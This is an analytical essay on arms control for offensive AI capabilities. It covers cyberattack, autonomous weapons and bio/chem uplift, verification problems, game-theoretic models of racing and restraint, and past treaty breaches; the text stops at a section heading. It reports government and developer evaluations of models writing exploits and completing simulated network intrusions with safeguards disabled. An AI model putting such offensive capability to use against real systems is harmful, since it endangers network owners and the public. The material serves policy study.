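# Arms control and restraint for offensive AI capabilities when rivals may not comply

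## What offensive AI capabilities, restraint and non-compliance are

Arms control means that rival states limit the weapons they develop, hold or use against each other. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, apply the term to every stage from research to use in battle, and to informal and even unspoken understandings as well as signed treaties. Arms control has always been rare. One reason, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, is that states need it most during wars and tense rivalries, when they trust each other least. Governments and companies now face the same difficulty with artificial intelligence (AI), because a rival may keep a means of attack that they give up.

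An offensive AI capability is an AI system's ability to carry out an attack or substantially help with one. Restraint is a choice not to research, build, hold, deploy, transfer or use a capability that one could have. A country that lacks the chips to train a strong model is therefore not exercising restraint. Restraint is unilateral if it does not wait for a rival to do the same, and conditional if it lasts only as long as rivals demonstrably hold back too. Pacing is a milder course in which developers deliberately slow their gains in AI capability without stopping development. An export control is a legal limit on selling a technology to foreign parties or giving them access to it, and is meant to limit a rival's capability rather than one's own. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline, is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting capability.

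### Three kinds of capability and the general model behind them

AI for cyberattack finds weaknesses in software and uses them to break into, spy on or disable computer systems. Outsiders can measure this offensive capability better than any other. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testing bodies, tested models on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. With their safeguards switched off, the strongest American models completed 28.5 steps on average. No defenders were watching the network, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would perform against a well-guarded target. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand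 warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away.

Autonomous weapons, the subject of long-running United Nations talks, are machines such as drones or unmanned ships that select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Their autonomy lies in the software, so they can look the same from outside as weapons without it. AI can help people develop biological and chemical weapons by explaining, planning or designing, but somebody still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work.

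A single frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far, can contribute to all of these. Lamberth and Scharre point out that general-purpose systems have cyber, chemical and biological know-how by default. Autonomous weapons depend more on purpose-built machinery, though a general model can help write the software that steers it. Developers can also create offensive capabilities without intending to. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a model that their employer, the American developer Anthropic, announced in April 2026 and withheld from general release. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to attack software; the skill came with general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy.

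Developers produce or improve such a model in a computation called a training run, and they often state its size as a total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). The computing power, or compute, comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Pre-training on a mass of text gives the model general knowledge, and post-training sharpens particular skills. The balance has shifted quickly towards post-training. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate that post-training took about 5 percent of the combined compute of Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI in early 2024, and a projection of 55 percent for late 2026. A rule that covered only pre-training would miss much of the compute that goes into a model.

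A follower can also copy some of a leader's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers legitimately distill their own models (CNAS, 2026); the dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) traces the technique through Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026. American agencies have more direct access to the same models. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) relays reports that Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations.

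### Offence, defence and the software flaw

Large programs contain flaws, and some of these, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider crash the program or take control of it. Defenders and attackers do the same work to find a vulnerability. Once they find one, a defender writes a patch to fix it, while an attacker writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it.

One could try to permit AI that finds and fixes flaws but forbid AI that writes exploits. In early 2026, models seemed to fall on either side of this line. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding and fixing flaws, but it turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, they got 181 working exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this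 step from a flaw to a complete attack worried them most.

But defenders want exploits too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Anthropic's bug-hunting procedure has the model attach one to its report for this reason, as volunteer maintainers already receive many worthless AI-written reports. Patches can also help attackers, who can study a public patch to learn where the flaw was. Mythos Preview can build exploits for known flaws that many users have not yet patched.

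Much then depends on who gets the finding first and how quickly they can act on it. By late May 2026 Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on its programme for defenders. Of the 530 serious flaws that the company had reported to the maintainers of open-source software, 75 had a patch, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. These were early figures, and some repairs go unannounced. Five months into the programme, however, the security firm VulnCheck (2026) still counted only 202 fixes for 26,153 findings. That ratio understates the maintainers' speed, since most findings had never reached them, but only about 7 percent of the 2,736 entries in Anthropic's disclosure ledger had a fix. Organisations that repair their own code do far better. Mozilla, for example, found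 and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run. They cite fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it breaks, which also raised fears of helping attackers but are now a standard part of defence. The comparison is fair, though it comes from a company with a product to sell. The same researchers concede that attackers could have the advantage at first, which is when states and companies have to decide about restraint.

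This difficulty is known more broadly as dual use. *Dual Use Deception*, by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, breaks it down into how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. AI that searches for software flaws is more like a fermenter than a missile silo. A silo is easy to recognise and stands apart from ordinary industry, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and sits in a factory full of legitimate trade secrets. An inspector therefore needs to see more, and the owner has more innocent reasons to hide things.

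### The stages at which restraint can apply

States have placed limits at many points in a weapon's life. The table gives one familiar treaty for each stage, with an invented AI rule of the same type. (A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained system; whoever has them can run it.)

| Stage | Familiar treaty | Comparable AI rule (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963: no nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | No experiments with AI that designs pathogens |
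| Development | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972: no development of biological weapons | No training runs meant to improve cyberattack |
| Possession | New START, 2010: ceilings on American and Russian strategic nuclear arms | No keeping of models above an agreed score on attack tests |
| Transfer | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968: nuclear-weapon states hand nuclear weapons to no one | No publishing of such models' weights |
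| Deployment | Outer Space Treaty, 1967: no nuclear weapons in orbit | No autonomous armed drones stationed along a disputed border |
| Use | Geneva Protocol, 1925: no chemical or biological weapons in war | No AI cyberattacks on hospitals |

Research matches its example least closely, because a test ban stops one type of experiment and leaves the rest of the science unrestricted. A single treaty can also cover more than one row. The biological weapons treaty bans development, stockpiling and transfer, whereas the earlier Geneva Protocol had prohibited only use, as UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* notes. The transfer rule in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* forbids both handing over a bomb and helping a state without nuclear weapons to make one.

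The stages from development to use are hard to separate with AI. A missile can take years to go from design to a base, whereas a trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy quickly and use at once. And if offensive skills develop as a by-product of general progress, a ban on developing them has to cover ordinary commercial training. Companies currently exercise much of their restraint at the transfer stage, by controlling who gets access. For example, an October notice in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the company's expanded Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three tiers of access to advanced cyber capabilities. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone may download, permanently give up that control. A developer can also lose it by accident, as Meta did when the weights of its language model LLaMA leaked onto a public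 message board.

### Evidence of use and evidence of development

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments, and the evidence needed depends on the stage being verified. Outsiders can often see a capability being used. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of rules on how autonomous naval vessels behave near other ships, which a foreign crew could check by watching the vessel, without examining its algorithm. Some uses can't be observed this way. A cyber intrusion does not by itself show who carried it out, and no adversary could see whether AI was advising a nuclear command post. Even when evidence of use is good, it arrives only after the attack.

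Checking compliance with a rule on development requires proof of what is happening inside a laboratory or data centre before the capability is used. States can watch each other from outside with their own satellites, signals intelligence and other "national technical means". These can identify the building and its power supply, but they cannot easily show which program is running. Inspectors could examine the software, but the owner could change it after they left.

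Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls a large training run a reasonably visible industrial event because it takes so many chips and so much power. Anthropic, in a statement that Goldstein quotes, considers training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos. These views are compatible because a data centre is hard to hide, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes, and its exterior doesn't show which one it is running. Monitoring is still worthwhile because it can produce evidence of development early enough to prevent breakout, a rapid move from compliance to a prohibited capability before others can respond.

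### Forms of non-compliance

A state that stays outside an agreement breaks no promise, but it may harm those who hold back as much as a cheat would. The current debate over slowing AI down is an example, though no treaty exists yet. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have backed some form of slowdown, while neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to go along.

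Open breach and secret cheating are both ways of breaking an agreement. Suppose two governments have agreed to limit the size of training runs. If one announces that it will exceed the limit because of a national emergency, that is open breach, and its rival knows at once. If it instead keeps declaring small runs while training a much larger model in an unreported data centre, that is secret cheating, and the rival can't respond until it finds the data centre.

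Legal circumvention means obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Before the First World War, states had banned poison gas only when projectiles delivered it, so Germany released the gas from canisters in its first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915. Chinese developers who cannot buy restricted American chips rent them abroad (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*), though the rule they circumvent is a rival's export law, not a treaty that China signed. Under the imagined ceiling, circumvention might not need a loophole in the drafting, because better training methods could let a government reach the feared capability with a run of permitted size. Daley separates this from the hidden data centre because better monitoring would not help if the government has broken no rule.

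Governments can also act through private firms or proxies. A state could, for example, promise to launch no AI cyberattacks, then leave them to a contractor or a criminal gang and deny any connection. Similarly, it could evade the ceiling by having several firms each train one part of a forbidden model. According to a critical commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, a White House memorandum of April 2026 alleged that entities based in China had used proxy accounts to distil American models on an industrial scale. The commentary attributes the charge to American unease about China's progress. Even if the charge is true, misconduct by companies does not prove that Beijing ordered it.

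### The main rivals in late 2026

The main rivals are the United States and China, and within them the companies that train the models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American companies at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and dozens of capable Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance. America leads by some months. A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability, and it is usually estimated from past delays. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In late November Ahmed put the gap at three to six months, perhaps nine, with index scores of 65 for the American Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in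 the state-owned China Daily, had reported that the difference in performance was down to about 3 percent, but a small difference in scores can still take months to close. The July tests by UK AISI and CAISI showed a clear American advantage in cyberattack. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, and in 41 attempts at writing exploits it never gained full control of the target program, which the best American models did about 20 times. The gap in cyber capability may be shrinking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found leading open-weight models, including China's DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. China has stayed this close with far less compute, about a sixteenth of the American total according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s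 AI runs on American chips*. Chan told a congressional committee in April that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence.

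## When rivals have reason to keep an agreement

Governments do not have to trust each other to limit their weapons. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two American strategists writing in 1961, defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a study of pauses in AI development, starts from the same definition. According to Daley, Schelling and Halperin also described arms control as an enlargement of military strategy. On that view, a government should judge an agreement much as it would judge a weapon, by whether it makes the country safer. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) sets out the classic aims of arms control, including making war less likely, limiting the damage if war comes, and spending less on preparing for it.

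Rivals can sign an agreement for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that successful agreements served disarmament, stability and one-sided advantage at once. If no higher authority can enforce an agreement, it lasts only while each side expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on others' choices, can show when this is the case.

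### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint and racing for offensive AI capabilities. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, for companies as well as countries. In the table, the first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff.

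| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China's payoffs are the same, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. A promise alone doesn't change this, because each government would still gain by breaking it.

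The assurance game ranks the outcomes differently. Game theorists also call it the stag hunt, after hunters who must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

| Assurance game | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing alone is now worth less than mutual restraint. This could be the case if a lone racer still ran a serious risk of losing control of its own system, or of thieves stealing it. The best reply to restraint is restraint, and the best reply to racing is racing, so everything depends on what each government expects of the other. Let p be the probability that the rival complies. The expected payoffs are then:

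- restrain: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- race: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is worthwhile only if 4p ≥ 2 + p, so p, the probability that the rival complies, must be at least 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as to comply should race, because racing has an expected payoff of 2.5 and restraint only 2, even though it would prefer that neither side raced. The threshold also depends on the payoff from restraining alone. Good cyber defences that raised this payoff from 0 to 1 would lower the threshold to 1/2, while a disastrous payoff of −2 would raise it to 4/5.

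Some evidence supports the assurance account. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought he would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, though he added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. But executives can say this without committing to anything, and these two speak for companies, not for the US or Chinese government.

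*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that people who want their country to win the race to artificial general intelligence see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and it rejects that view. It argues that racing creates its own dangers, that its benefits may be smaller than supporters think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race.

Rivals have more reason to keep an agreement when the winner of a race gains only a small advantage. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing lowers the safety level from 1 to 0.85. If that means an 85 percent chance of avoiding disaster, a racer who is certain to win can expect 0.85, while two evenly matched players who both keep to full safety can expect 1 − W/2 each. Mutual restraint is then better than racing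 alone whenever W is below 0.3. A player who expects the winner to take nearly everything will see the same situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, denies that the rivals share an interest. In his view, China and Russia want to overturn the order that American governments call stability. If he is right about China, it has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and would race whatever the United States did. The United States should then race too, even if it would prefer mutual restraint. But his argument is about strategic rivalry in general, and a government that wants to overturn the existing order may still not want an AI system it cannot control.

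The ranking probably differs by capability. Lamberth and Scharre observe that states resist limits on weapons of high military value, even very destructive ones, which is why nuclear disarmament has not been achieved while most states have given up chemical weapons. By that reasoning, the assurance game describes AI that designs pathogens better than AI that breaks into foreign networks, a routine task for intelligence agencies.

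Payoff tables also leave out disputes over terms, which can prevent an agreement between two governments that both want one. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* attributes to Schelling the idea that parties share the benefits of cooperation but each wants the best terms for itself. "Both restrain" could mean equal ceilings or a freeze that preserves an American lead, and China would not value the two equally.

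### Detection and the gain from cheating

Rivals can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma because they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose both sides start with restraint and choose again each period, such as a month. If one cheats, the other detects it with probability q in each period of cheating, and responds by racing forever. Let T be the payoff per period from cheating while the rival still complies, R from mutual restraint, and P from mutual racing. A government weights the next period's payoff by δ, a number between 0 and 1, so at δ = 0.9 that payoff counts for nine tenths of the same payoff now.

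A government that always complies gets R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A government that cheats once gets T immediately. From the next period it gets P for ever if the rival has caught it, and R for ever if not. The total is

T + δ[qP + (1 − q)R]/(1 − δ).

Compliance pays if R/(1 − δ) is at least as large. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

**q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / [δ(R − P)]**

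The top of the fraction reflects the immediate gain from cheating, and the bottom reflects the future loss if the rival finds out. The threshold is the same for a state that plans to keep cheating until it is caught.

With R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the condition becomes q ≥ (T − 3)/18. The table's last column shows the same calculation for a less patient government.

| Gain from cheating (T) | Detection needed per period, δ = 0.9 | Detection needed per period, δ = 0.8 |
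|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.50 | none suffices |
| 21 | 1.00 | none suffices |
| above 21 | none suffices | none suffices |

Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. A cheat who is certain to be caught and gains 21 now also gets 30, because the mutual racing that follows is worth 9. The ceiling is therefore 21, since any larger gain makes cheating worthwhile even when detection is certain.

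A decisive lead, one that would let its holder dominate from then on, undermines the agreement in two ways. It makes T very large, because the cheat gains much more than a brief advantage. It also weakens the punishment, because a rival that has fallen too far behind cannot bring the cheat's payoff back down to P. Daley therefore considers reciprocal monitoring most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will become durable. He argues that if a large lead does become permanent, a country that expects to win it has no incentive to take part. So far leads in AI have lasted only months, which is a reason to think T is moderate for now, but this is weak evidence about systems that could greatly speed up their own development.

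The formula leaves out several things that matter in practice. It assumes that a cheat starts each month no further ahead than the last, but a real developer that kept cheating would build up a lead until it was caught, which at q = 0.11 would take nine months on average. If six uninterrupted months were enough for breakout, the developer would have an almost even chance of completing it undetected.

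The formula also assumes no false alarms. Because the punishment is permanent, a single false accusation ends the agreement. If the chance of wrongly accusing a compliant rival were 2 percent per period, an agreement that both sides kept would last 50 periods on average. Racing also hurts the punisher, so the threat to race may not be believable. Lamberth and Scharre do cite evidence that governments reciprocate. James Morrow studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that when one side violated the laws of war, the other almost always did too. Accidents can also trigger retaliation, as happened after German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940.

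Gan adds the missing element of time to a game in which a leader and a follower agree to pause. Each side pays for monitoring, and cooperation is possible if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in Gan's example, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a side that secretly resumes work can reach the frozen frontier. The follower begins six months behind and would at first need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. After two years of pause, it would need only 5.74 months. The necessary monitoring becomes too expensive once this time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

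Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. If both countries also carry out matching safety research and verify it, they can cooperate until month 25.5. At the outset, a follower with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan took several of the inputs from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the exact months deserve little confidence. The more dependable finding is that monitoring that is sufficient at signing can become inadequate even if nobody cheats.

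### Why rivals refuse to be watched

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why rivals seldom let each other monitor their arms, even if detection would make agreements hold. In its model, state B can arm in secret. State A can respond with arms or force, or it can offer B a better settlement of their disputes in return for not arming. B decides whether to allow monitoring or stay closed, in which case A has only its own intelligence to go on.

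Each attempt by B to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ. A deal spares both states the cost of arming and conflict, and this saving is a surplus, S, from which A can reward B. B has no reason to cheat secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapon, and V is what B gets when A punishes it. The left side is the reward B could lose, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, whether through monitoring or because the finished weapon appears. The right side is B's expected gain from trying, minus the cost.

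Transparency (τ) must therefore be high enough to deter B from cheating, which is the transparency requirement. But inspectors who visit a base to check for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. More transparency thus improves A's prospects in a war or an arms race, and beyond a certain point A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement. An agreement with inspections is possible only if some level of transparency is both high enough to deter B from cheating and low enough to keep B safe. In an appendix, they show that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

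They show that if openness did not reduce security, the states could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. This seems to contradict the ceiling of 21 in the repeated dilemma. The results differ partly because their model uses short periods, so a cheat gains little before the other side can react, whereas in the dilemma a cheat receives T for a whole period even when detection is certain. They also compare cheating with having no agreement, in which case B would have armed just as quickly and A would have reacted just as slowly. A therefore loses nothing by signing, and both save money. For AI, a quick reaction is a more reasonable assumption for a training run that takes months than for a finished model, which its owner can copy in hours.

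Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods whose arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for both hiding weapons and protecting him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

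Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but never agreed on air and land forces. Limits on those forces would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. In the 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" to police a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept its own proposal. The final treaty used more limited inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

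These cases show that governments worried about exposure, and in the missile negotiations they reached agreement after that worry eased. They are weaker evidence that exposure was the decisive obstacle in every case. Coe and Vaynman claim that without this worry Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the war, but that cannot be tested.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could do the monitoring and report only whether a state complies, provided that both sides trust it and neither can infiltrate it. Better sensors would also help by letting states watch from outside. A freer flow of information within each country would help too, because more open societies are easier to monitor. Monitoring is difficult between the United States and China because China is much more closed.

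Daley applies the same trade-off to AI. A monitor checking the size of a training run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites are used for national-security work. AI also helps analysts draw such conclusions from harmless-looking records. A state that fears this will release less information, which leaves its rival less certain and more insistent on access.

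### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* predicts the prospects for arms control from two features of dual-use technology. Inspectors must look more closely when a weapon is harder to distinguish from civilian goods, and they may see more of a state's other secrets when it is more widely integrated. The paper classifies 24 technologies, which make 29 cases because some changed over time.

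| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles (2 cases, such as long-range missiles after 1970) | Secrets at risk, but states can manage (16 cases, such as warships) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Close inspection necessary, but often tolerable (6 cases, such as nuclear technology) | The "dead zone" (5 cases, such as cyber weapons and drones) |

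Nuclear technology shows that states can agree on arms control even when military equipment closely resembles civilian equipment. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but inspecting it reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so many governments could let inspectors in. In the dead zone, states need intrusive inspection, but it would reveal too much about their other military capabilities. The only agreement that Vaynman and Volpe found in this zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems.

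Technologies can move between these categories. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, in part because Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos and space rockets had grown larger, and the Americans dropped their demand for inspections. Satellites moved in the opposite direction. They took on more military and commercial tasks, and a craft that could dock with another to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons produced no agreement.

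Coe and Vaynman instead credit better spy satellites for the success of missile talks in the 1970s. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the satellites helped, but argue that the change in the rockets had its own effect. The disagreement matters for AI. Better sensors might be enough if the main obstacle was observing from outside, but if it was resemblance, even sensors covering every data centre would not reveal whether a program inside was learning to defend networks or attack them.

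Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, because any sign of its purpose lies deep in the software and because armed forces and companies will use AI for almost everything. They base this prediction on judgement about how AI will develop and on only five past cases in the dead zone. They suggest that states regulate behaviour more than capability, even though evidence of use comes only after an attack.

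Rules that restrict only military AI require a way to tell it apart from civilian AI. A ceiling on all large training runs would avoid that need. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option for the 1930s, when the powers could have made hidden armies much easier to detect by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody wanted to give up that much. A ceiling on training would be a smaller sacrifice because existing models would stay in use, but countries would have to forgo the civilian benefits of stronger models to make the rule verifiable. Daley places large computing clusters, which are easier to find than to inspect, between missile silos and biological laboratories in ease of monitoring.

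### Race models and the effect of information

A well-known early model of AI competition suggests that information can weaken restraint, whereas most of the reasoning so far treats it as a help. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

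A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than corner-cutting. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own safety level, under three conditions: teams know no team's capability, only their own, or every team's. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

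| Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. When capabilities are public, a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. A team that does not know where it stands has less reason to think that cutting corners would decide the race. In the last row, though, where skill and enmity are both low, publishing everyone's capability is safer than letting each team know only its own. Less enmity reduces the danger in most conditions, and adding teams usually increases it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, also from 2026, that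 dividing an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts them towards speed.

This "curse of too much information" concerns information about rivals' capabilities, not about whether they are keeping an agreement. The teams in the model also choose only once, so none can see a rival slow down and do the same in response. The model therefore gives a reason for caution about publishing test scores in a close race, but not a reason to reject verification. In practice, though, monitoring would often reveal both capability and compliance.

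In later models, developers can observe and react to each other, which makes information more useful. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms decide when to stop developing, and a stop is permanent. If each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, the frontier never passes a certain limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

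Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to the end, much as in the assurance game. With high trust, two rational firms will very probably stop. Faster detection can do harm when trust is moderate, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. This can prevent an early stop until detection is fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

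Punishment can also come from outsiders. *To regulate or not* (2019) models careless developers as faster than careful ones. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a version of this model in which developers split each round's market benefit in proportion to their speed, and a careless developer that is caught gets nothing. A careless developer twice as fast as a careful competitor takes two thirds of the market if it isn't caught, but a chance of exposure above one quarter brings its expected share below half. Customers can punish a company this way, but they can't punish a military agency building AI for attack, because it doesn't depend on customers.

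Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow firms to speed up, slow down and pause as often as they like. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady pace, g, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the leading system gets ahead of it, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. The outcome depends on a measure of that risk, λ, on α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and on β, the rate at which a rival's progress lowers it:

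- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. They earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so there is no shared interest for an agreement to protect.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing can last. Both firms prefer pacing except at the lower boundary, but neither can bring it about alone.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and unconditional racing cannot, because even a leader facing a determined racer gains by slowing down for a while.

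With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries lie at 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries and so favours pacing. The firms in this model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

In their last variation, a developer keeps a system to itself, and a rival discovers it only when the developer deploys it, after a fixed delay. In the middle range of risk, pacing holds only if this delay is short enough, and the longest tolerable delay increases with the risk. With the same values, a constant risk once safety falls behind, and a discount rate of 3, the longest tolerable delay is about seven times as long at a risk of 0.9 as at 0.6. Developers who see little danger would thus need to learn about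 each other's unreleased models very quickly for pacing to hold.

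## What happened when states broke earlier arms agreements

In theory, an agreement's survival depends heavily on how soon one side notices that the other has broken it. The delay in noticing has ranged from none to almost a decade, and the complying states have responded in very different ways. The table compares six agreements that a state broke, suspended or left.

| Agreement | Breach or exit | Time until others made the charge | What the others did |
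|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme | Nine years from Soviet membership to a formal American charge | Stayed in, later imposed sanctions |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Russia built a banned missile | About six years from the first signs | The United States left in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Russia stopped inspections and data | None, as Russia announced its suspension | The United States withheld its own data but kept the limits |
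| Chemical Weapons Convention (Syria joined in 2013) | Syria hid some weapons and used them | Months to confirm use, years to name the attacker | Air strikes and loss of voting rights, but nobody left |
| US-China understanding on commercial cyber theft, 2015 | China allegedly went on stealing | Weeks or years, depending on who was counting | Criminal charges |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Five of Russia's neighbours left, though Russia had never joined | No breach to detect | Norway, also a neighbour, stayed |

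### Secret cheating by the Soviet Union and Russia

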